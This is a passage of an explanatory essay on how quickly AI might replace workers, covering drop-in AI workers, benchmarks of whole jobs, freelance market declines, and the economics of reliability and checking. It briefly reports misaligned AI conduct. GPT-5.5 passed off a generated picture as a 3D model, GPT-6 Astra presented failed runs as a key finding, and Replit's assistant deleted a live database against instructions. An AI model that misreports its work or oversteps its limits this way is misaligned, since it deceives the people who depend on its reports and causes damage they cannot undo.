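The same AI system can equip a skilled worker or replace her, depending on who uses it. An illustrator may need years to work an image generator into her methods, but a client who would have commissioned her can try the same generator one evening and never contact her. The client can move much faster because he only has to choose a substitute for her work.

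A tool can also replace workers without doing anyone's whole job. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators who each handle 100 pages a week, and AI doubles what each can do. If customers still want 1,000 pages, the agency needs only five translators. If lower prices lead customers to order 2,000 pages, all ten keep their jobs.

In other cases AI replaces skill while the workers stay. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful. Clients may believe that a cheap freelancer with AI now does nearly as well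 as an expensive one.

### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a drop-in worker in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that could simply join a company as a remote colleague to arrive while companies were still fitting weaker models into their work. The economic effect might then come as a jump.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares such a system to an immigrant. An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. An AI that could do every part of a job better and more cheaply would remove the first need, because it could move into a role that already exists. A highly educated and skilled immigrant finds work within weeks, and Byrnes sees no reason why such an AI should take decades. (He thinks it might remove the second need as well, by founding companies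 of its own.)

A drop-in AI worker could cut a firm's costs substantially without any change to the workplace, because salaries are a large expense. If they make up 60% of a firm's costs, and AI does half of the employees' work for a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 27%. The history of electricity seems to count against this, since electric motors that turned a factory's old line shafts did little for productivity. But one reason is that fuel was a much smaller part of a factory's costs. Redesigning the workplace around AI might bring further gains later, as unit drive did in factories.

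This argument depends on AI doing the whole job. If AI does only four-fifths of it, the firm still needs someone for the rest and has to reorganise, as firms did with earlier technologies, by working out how to divide the job and check the results.

### Which causes of delay would disappear

The older technologies had to wait for plant, skill, organisation and law. Substitution would affect each of them differently.

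Factory owners were slow to electrify because they had already paid for their old plant and would not write it off. But employers pay wages every month, so an AI that does the same job for less saves them money almost at once, apart from any redundancy pay. Offices also have most of the equipment an AI worker would need, though someone has to build the data centres that run the AI. AI can't replace workers who do physical jobs, such as electricians, until someone makes and pays for suitable robots.

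Many firms invested in technology useful for AI before they planned to use AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American firms that took up remote work during the pandemic. Some felt pressure to offer it because they competed for staff with employers that did, which let him separate the effect of remote work from a general enthusiasm for technology. Where this pressure raised the remote share of a firm's hiring by 10 percentage points in 2021–22, the share of its job adverts that mentioned generative AI rose by 0.4 points in 2023–24. Companies told investors that remote work had led them to invest in data systems, cloud computing and security, and they mentioned the same investments when they discussed AI.

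Schubert's result supports the claim that AI needs complementary investment, but also suggests that some firms had already made part of that investment. A firm whose staff work remotely already has the channels through which a drop-in AI worker would receive instructions and return work. But his data on job adverts end in September 2024, when few AI systems could have filled such a role.

Of the causes of slow adoption, the need for skilled workers is the one that AI would weaken most by replacing them. This is a problem for Jeffrey Ding's theory, which depends on the need for many ordinary engineers. AI could write the software that connects a hospital's records to a new system, and then teach the staff to use it. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written after early access to OpenAI's model, calls it a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. It reports that the model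 helped to choose and train models, deployed and debugged entire systems, and directed other AI agents. If every country can rent such an engineer at the same price, a shortage of engineering graduates holds a country back less, and Ding's count of universities becomes a weaker guide to which country will gain.

But these testers understood AI engineering, so they knew what to ask for and could recognise a bad answer. A hospital without engineers might lack that knowledge. Schubert also found that technical and managerial skills predicted faster adoption of generative AI where there was suitable work for it. Skilled people still mattered in 2023–24, even though chatbots could already write code.

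A firm could take on its first AI worker without reorganising, but the need to reorganise would probably delay it in taking on a hundred. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a 2025 essay, compares a manager of fast AI workers to someone who returns from holiday every morning, because the AI team has done two weeks' work overnight. A firm that runs on weekly meetings and personal approvals would have to change how it makes decisions to use many such workers.

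The law may hardly change. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, a hospital has to keep a doctor to sign the prescription even if AI makes the decision, so AI that could replace the doctor is still legally a tool. Liability has a similar effect, since a firm wants a responsible person to have looked at anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Lawmakers may not act even if the potential gains are large. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that existing laws and institutions already hold back much simpler kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure.

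### How far an AI resembles a skilled immigrant

Even the most talented newcomer is of limited use on the first day, because she doesn't know where the files are, whom to ask or what the boss dislikes. Much of this isn't written down, but she learns it within a few months. According to *35 Thoughts*, AI models do everything "in their first hour on the job", because developers freeze a model when they release it and it learns nothing lasting from its work.

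The essay doubted that a model could make up for this by keeping a long record of its work. Newer systems have weakened that objection. Latent.Space's testers found that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread of work, far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. But a record helps only if the model can draw the right lesson from it. The research organisation Epoch AI gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the result was cluttered with information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart.

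If AI does learn to pick up such things, it will have an advantage over any immigrant, because a firm could copy it. A firm could teach one AI accountant how the business works, then start twenty more with the same knowledge. Sharing what the AI learns with other firms would be harder. *35 Thoughts* notes that an accounting AI would also have learned its clients' secrets, and that merging it with an AI trained on the job as a therapist might not work. Each firm might therefore have to onboard its own AI, but only once for each kind of role.

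In some ways, employers can establish trust in an AI more easily than in a new hire. An employer knows an applicant from a few references and an interview, whereas thousands of firms can try the same model and compare results. But some of AI's failures are hard to notice. In one test, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model itself was crude and malformed. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding. An employer who has to check for such mistakes can't let the AI do the job unsupervised.

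The comparison also understates the legal obstacles. A foreign doctor or lawyer may wait years for permission to practise, so "within weeks" isn't true of every skilled immigrant. An AI system can't hold a licence, sign a contract in its own name or pay damages, so a person or company has to do these things for it.

Finally, one immigrant fills one vacancy, but copies of a successful AI could apply in the same month for every vacancy of a certain kind, and for jobs that people already hold. The ease with which a labour market absorbs one newcomer therefore shows that a single employer could act quickly, but not that the whole economy would adjust to millions as quickly.

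### Tests of whole jobs and projects

Researchers can test more directly whether AI can act as a drop-in worker by giving it complete paid projects. The Remote Labor Index uses projects from the freelance market, such as a ring design, an animated advertisement and a floor plan. Human judges compare AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which AI did at least as well. Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Remote Labor Index*, lists 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000.

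When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. The average project was worth about $580, and the testers capped Fable 5's cost at $150 per project. A client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would have spent up to $150 per project to save an average of about $92, not counting the time needed to check the work. At those prices, trying AI first would start to save money at a success rate of about 26%, which is not far off if progress continues.

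The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. AI's ability to do a day's programming is therefore little help in predicting when it will be able to do a day's work in another occupation.

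AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of single pieces of professional work. According to an EconoTimes report on GPT-6 Astra (2026), GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced that model. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, listed five other leading models in September 2026. They scored 79 to 86% on the tasks OpenAI had published, but only 58 to 65% on Mercor's extended version. Some models may have done well on the published tasks partly because their training had prepared them for those tasks. The extended version may also be harder, but that alone would not explain why Fable 5 came last of the five on the published tasks and first on the extended version.

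Other tests put AI in conditions closer to a workplace. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include banking, law and consulting tasks that take several hours and require ordinary office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks in small simulated companies. Zapier checks only the records the AI leaves behind, not what the AI reports about its work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) uses difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

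| Test | Work | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | September 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% | September 2026 |
| GDPval, extended | single pieces of work in 44 occupations | 65.3% | September 2026 |
| AutomationBench | human-resources tasks in a simulated company | 43.3% | late 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | complete freelance projects | 15.8% | July 2026 |
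| GDPx | hard tasks in high-value fields | 12% | November 2026 |

The tests are scored differently, so the table can't show which kind of work is closest to automation. One model's results are easier to compare. Fable 5 scored 79% on the published GDPval tasks, 65% on the extended set and 16% on complete freelance projects, so its success on single tasks would have been a very poor guide to its success on whole projects.

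Even the freelance projects are simpler than a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over a digital profession end to end, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants, written it down and collected the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

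To get closer to a real job, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models met 65% of the requirements that the organisation sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues explain that this was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two newer models did not meet the standard either. However, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

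A firm that gives AI its charts to make this year and its data analysis the next will not see AI workers arrive suddenly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found the same gradual pattern on a much larger scale. In over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, AI's performance improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps. This counts against Aschenbrenner's picture, but not decisively. Steady progress on tasks could still lead to sudden changes in employment, because an employer may keep a worker for years while AI can't do one essential part of her job, then dismiss her as soon as it can.

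### What clients of freelancers have done

The freelance market is a good place to look for early substitution, because a client can simply not advertise a project, without dismissing anyone or changing any procedures. SmarterArticles reports that Siddiq and Zhang's study found a drop of about 7% in demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

More recent counts show larger falls. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) ("Freelance platforms' data show that it is getting harder to earn money on the side"), collects several. The data company Vollna found that Upwork postings in 2025 were down 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less.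 These figures probably overstate AI's effect, because clients may also leave Upwork for other reasons. Still, AI is a plausible reason why the simplest projects fell most.

Substitution probably took several years to become noticeable in this market because AI could not do most of the projects, as the Remote Labor Index suggests. Slow reorganisation can't explain the delay, since clients had almost nothing to reorganise. The freelance market therefore supports one part of the drop-in argument, that clients can switch quickly where AI is good enough and they want only a finished product.

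Some freelancers have gained from AI. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but income per contract fell by 13%, according to Huxiu. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both findings can be true if AI-related projects pay more than other projects but less than they did a year ago.

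### New firms built around AI

AI could also spread without existing firms reorganising, if new firms designed around it took their customers. A new law firm, for example, could start with AI that drafts documents and a few lawyers who check them, so it would not have to dismiss junior staff or change old procedures.

In the computer age this process was slow, with new firms' share of American employment growing by about two percentage points a year. At that pace, firms founded since ChatGPT's release would employ about a tenth of workers after five years, and most of those firms would be ordinary restaurants and builders. But employment may understate the influence of firms built around AI. If such firms employed a tenth of all workers, and each of those workers produced three times as much as a worker elsewhere, the firms would produce a quarter of total output.

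Established firms can adopt AI faster than new firms have usually replaced old ones. One sign is the rapid growth in use among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers, though a firm can use a lot of AI without changing how it works. New firms are more likely to matter where the best way to use AI differs so much from existing practice that established firms resist it.

AI might let new firms grow faster than they did in the past. A successful start-up normally has to find, hire and train people, which limits how fast it can grow. If AI did most of the work, the firm could expand by renting more computing power. Huxiu gives the example of an experienced marketing consultant on Upwork who used AI to take on twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%. One consultant is weak evidence, but her case shows how a small business can grow without hiring the assistants it would once have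 needed.

New firms would still have to win customers, and in some fields obtain licences and capital. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced AI earns a high return. If so, new firms could change software or finance within a few years while most other industries stayed much as they were. New firms can do little in government, because they cannot compete with public bodies such as the tax office.

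## How reliable AI must be before it replaces a person

A firm can use AI that makes many mistakes if somebody checks its work. The firm can do without the checker only when the mistakes would cost less than the checking. How fast AI replaces people therefore depends on its reliability as well as its capabilities, and its reliability seems to have improved more slowly than its capabilities.

### Ability and reliability

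Most tests report only the share of tasks that an AI system completes. Two agents that each complete half the tasks in a test can differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer. A steady agent might always succeed at the same half and always fail at the rest, while an erratic agent might have an even chance at every task. An employer could give the steady agent the tasks it reliably completes and keep the rest for people, but would have to supervise the erratic agent on every task.

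Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by giving agents each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

Both agents complete half of the tasks, but the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at every task scores only 0.64.

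Consistency is one of four aspects of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

| Aspect | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | low in all models, and often no better in larger ones |
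| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions could make them fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | stated confidence became more accurate on average, but was no better at picking out failures on the assistant tasks |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

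Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. The study included only 26 customer-service tasks and predates GPT-6 Astra. Two of its six researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, expect AI to spread slowly. Still, the study helps explain why programmers adopted AI so readily while firms hesitated to let it deal with customers alone, because programmers can review code before using it, while a chatbot's answers go straight to customers.

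Ability guarantees reliability only at a 100% success rate, because an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be inconsistent, and employers have to decide what to do with the agents available now.

### How errors add up

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is:

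*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

To succeed 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the AI never corrects a mistake. If it corrected nine out of ten, it would complete the 100 steps about 90% of the time. An AI's ability to correct mistakes can therefore matter more than its accuracy on each step. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems in early 2026 still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

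### METR's time horizons

METR measures how well AI handles longer tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and estimates how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a professional takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work rather than how long the AI spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

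| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 1 hour | about 12 |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), and those for GPT-5 are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The work-week figure is presumably METR's usual 50% horizon. If the table's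 ratios hold for Astra, its 80% horizon is a twelfth to a quarter as long, or between 3 and 10 hours.

METR considers the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons very similar, but the gap between the horizons widened across these three models. Part of the widening may come from uncertainty about how long each task takes a person, which METR (2026) notes probably makes the 80% horizons too short and the best models' 50% horizons too long. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%.

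The newest figures are also very imprecise. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so too few remained to show its limits.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)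 found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Horizons on real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The people who attempted them were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee less than two hours.

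AI seems to perform much worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. Faisal reports the 80% horizons from this data as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates were converted from scores on a different index of AI ability, which may exaggerate the difference. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete. Naam discusses both objections, but they would have to explain nearly all of the gap for METR's horizons to be a good guide to ordinary work.

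Reliability also varies by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents perform internally. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model). A company could therefore have agents monitor training runs while its engineers kept doing most of the difficult programming.

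### From 50% to 99%

An agent that fails half the time is useless for most unsupervised work, so an employer would like to know the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate it. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If half of its attempts survive the first *T* minutes, half of the survivors will survive the next *T* minutes, and so on:

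*chance of success at a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)*

*T* is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Setting the chance of success to 99% gives the 99% horizon:

*t = T × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ T ÷ 69*

An AI with an 8-hour horizon at 50% success would therefore have a 99% horizon of only 7 minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 8 hours would take 69-fold growth, or just over six doublings. At the rate METR reported when Ord wrote, one doubling every seven months, this would take about three and a half years. At the recent rate of one every 3.6 months, it would take less than two. Each further "nine", from 99% to 99.9% and so on, would take another 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent rate.

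Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during the task:

*chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)*

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. Hamilton found *k* to be about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for the people in METR's data, so for both, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The table applies the formula to a worker with a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

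| Failure rate | Success at a 16-hour task | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 7 minutes |
| Falling, as for AI | 35% | 25 seconds |
| Falling, as for people | 41% | 0.3 seconds |

The last figure is clearly wrong, because skilled people can work for more than a third of a second before their risk of failure reaches 1%, so the formula is unreliable this far from the data. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord says it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, which would be about 8 minutes in this example. If Hamilton's curve is right, an AI's time horizon must double about ten times to raise its success rate at 8-hour tasks from 50% to 99%, which would take three years at the recent rate. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

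An AI's failure rate can fall as an attempt goes on even if the AI never repairs its mistakes. Some tasks may simply be harder, so attempts at them fail early and the attempts that remain are mostly at easy tasks. GPT-5's results suggest something like this. METR found that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An employer who can tell which tasks such an AI succeeds at could use it safely well before its average success rate reached 99%.

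### The reliability threshold

The reliability threshold is the error rate below which giving a task to AI costs an employer less than having a person do it, including the cost of errors and checking.

Suppose a person does a job for $50 and gets it wrong 2% of the time, and each uncaught error costs the firm $1,000. The average cost is $50 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $70 per job. An AI does the same job for $2 and gets a share *e* of the jobs wrong, so its average cost is $2 + *e* × $1,000. This is less than $70 if *e* is below 6.8%, so the firm saves money by using the AI even if it makes three times as many mistakes as the person.

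The firm could also pay someone $20 to check each job and correct any errors found. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the average cost is $22 + *e* × $100. This beats the original worker as long as the AI gets less than 48% of jobs wrong. Dropping the check would save $20 a job, but it would let through errors that cost *e* × $900 on average. It therefore pays only if *e* is below 2.2%. In general:

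*dropping the check pays if e < cost of the check ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error)*

The table repeats the calculation for errors that cost $100,000.

| Cost of an error | AI with a checker beats an unchecked person | AI alone beats an unchecked person | Dropping the checker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | below 48% | below 6.8% | below 2.2% |
| $100,000 | below 20% | below 2.05% | below 0.022% |

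Replacing the person who checks the work is much harder for AI than replacing the person who does it, especially when errors are expensive. If an error costs $100,000, the AI is worth using even if it fails at one job in five, but a person should still check its work until it fails at fewer than one in 4,500. A sensible firm would check a person's work too, which would cut the person's average cost per job from $2,050 to $270. To compete with that, the AI working alone would have to get fewer than 0.27% of jobs wrong.

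Time horizons give a rough idea of how long the supervised stage might last. If Ord's original model holds and horizons double every 3.6 months, an AI's error rate on such a job would fall from 20% to 0.022% in ten doublings, or three years. With Hamilton's falling failure rate, the same improvement would take about 17 doublings, or five years. These estimates assume that progress on METR's tidy tasks carries over to real jobs, which Naam's figures give reason to doubt. But even if the longer estimate doubled to ten years, it would still be much shorter than the productivity lag of steam or electricity.

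The firm also needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.2%, the firm would have to see the AI complete about 135 jobs in a row without an error. For 0.022%, it would need about 13,500. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the firm has to repeat much of this testing each time.

The cost of an error is hard to estimate as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose that 99 errors out of 100 cost $10 and the other costs $99,000. The average is about $1,000, but a firm that had seen 50 errors would have a 61% chance of having seen only the $10 kind. In that case it would put the cost of an error at $10 and drop the check far too early. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a live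 database despite instructions not to.

### Driverless cars

Checking office work usually costs less than doing it, but a person who sits at the wheel of a taxi ready to take over costs as much as a driver. A driverless taxi company therefore saves nothing until it can remove that person, which may be why driverless taxis have taken so long. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

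Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers on average. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even this record is too short to show much about deaths, because American roads see slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance.

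Despite Waymo's good average crash rate, California barred its cars from freeways on November 11, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, although the company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars continued to run on city streets. Besides average crash rates, regulators evidently considered behaviour that would be strange in a human driver and that several cars had shown, presumably because they ran the same software.

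Waymo's history only partly supports the forecast of slow diffusion. The technology took 17 years to reach its present, still modest scale, but passengers had almost nothing to learn and cities did not have to rebuild their roads. Most of the delay came from making the cars reliable enough, much as the cost and design of the engine slowed the spread of steam power. If AI becomes reliable sooner in other fields, Waymo's history gives little reason to expect them to wait as long.

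### Recognising doubtful cases

AI that can pick out its own doubtful cases needs less checking. In the example with $1,000 errors, suppose the AI gets 5% of jobs wrong. The average cost per job is $27 if a person checks every job and $52 if nobody checks any. Now suppose the AI marks a tenth of its jobs as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. Checking only the marked jobs lowers the average cost to $18. The firm does nine-tenths less checking, even though the AI makes as many errors as before.

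Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess at facts instead of declining to answer. The independent firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had given a wrong answer, instead of declining, to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

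These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not all questions. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would be wrong on 12% of all questions. One that knew only 60% but guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would be wrong on 1.6%. The less knowledgeable model could be the better one to leave unsupervised if someone else could handle the questions it declined.

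The wide range suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing and could reduce it without waiting for more capable models. But declining to answer a factual question is simpler than detecting, halfway through a long task, that an earlier step has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on assistant tasks, which are closer to the second case, and found that the newest models were no better at detecting their failures.

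### Work that is cheap to check

AI can be useful even if it usually fails, as long as checking its work costs almost nothing. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time, a firm that can instantly recognise a correct result pays an average of $200 for each one, which would be extremely cheap for a difficult mathematical proof.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. According to The Record, Anthropic published four papers in November 2026 on cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model and proofs checked in Lean. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, but they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. Even an ordinary written proof is usually much quicker to check than to find.

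AI affected mathematics quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. The count measures discoveries, not how many mathematicians use AI, but so many problems could not have been resolved in six months if each result had needed years of testing.

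Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games saw a similar change. A volunteer team used to need years to write code that produced the same program as the original. By October 2026 people were doing this with AI, and 404 Media reported that the hobbyist site decomp.dev had announced it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot explained that the work suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original game.

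Easy checking is one reason for this speed, but it also helped that neither group needed a licence and that hobbyists have no employer whose procedures must change. Automatic checking also lets AI practise without users, so AI becomes both more capable and easier to use in the same fields. Mathematics and programming are therefore poor guides to how quickly AI will spread in management or medicine, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

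METR's newest tests include some work of that kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and staff judged none of them good enough. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some progress, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

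### Can AI replace the checker?

The threshold already accounts for human mistakes, which people who expect rapid change often point to in reply. The human error rate can be high. In METR's data, skilled people succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. One of the tests that Rabanser and colleagues used originally had 50 airline customer-service tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the scoring key.

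Human checkers also get bored and miss errors, especially when errors are rare. If the checker in the earlier example caught only half of the errors instead of 90%, dropping the check would save money once the AI's error rate fell below 4%, rather than 2.2%. If each error cost $100,000, though, the AI would still have to fail at fewer than one job in 2,500 before dropping the check saved money.

A firm might instead use AI to check the work. Suppose an AI gets 5% of its jobs wrong, each error costs $100,000, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors for almost nothing, leaving an error rate of 0.5%. If a third and a fourth AI each caught 90% of the remaining errors, the rate would fall to 0.05% and then to 0.005%, well below the 0.022% at which the firm could drop the human check. But if all the checkers missed the same errors, the rate would stay at 0.5% no matter how many the firm added.

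The GPT-5 results show why such overlap matters. If the model had failed at random half the time, three attempts at a task would all have failed only one time in eight. But it always failed at about a third of the tasks, so retrying could not have reduced its failure rate below about a third. Checking an answer may be easier than producing one, and a model from another company may have different weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading developers' models had similar overall reliability, but that doesn't show whether they fail at the same tasks.

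Shared errors also make AI riskier than people with the same average error rate. A thousand accountants who each make mistakes 2% of the time will mostly make different mistakes at different times. If a thousand firms use the same model, one flaw could put the same mistake into all their accounts on the same day.

The most useful checks work differently from the AI they check. For example, Lean checks proofs by applying fixed logical rules, and a firm can check its accounts against a bank statement. Firms could devise more such tests for their own work, which would be another form of complementary investment. AI might eventually design these tests too, but METR's staff could not use any of the evaluations that AI designed for them.

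## Work that AI cannot speed up and its hold on growth

Even AI that never made a mistake would do only part of an economy's work, and the rest could limit how much total output grew. A builder whose AI draws perfect plans in a second still has to wait for the concrete to set. This wait is a bottleneck task, meaning one that production requires and AI does not speed up. Economists also call such tasks weak links, and often illustrate them with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a single brittle rubber seal failed.

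### When half the work costs nothing

Economists usually calculate the effect with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use about 5% more of it relative to the rest. With one group of tasks that AI automates and another that it doesn't, the function is:

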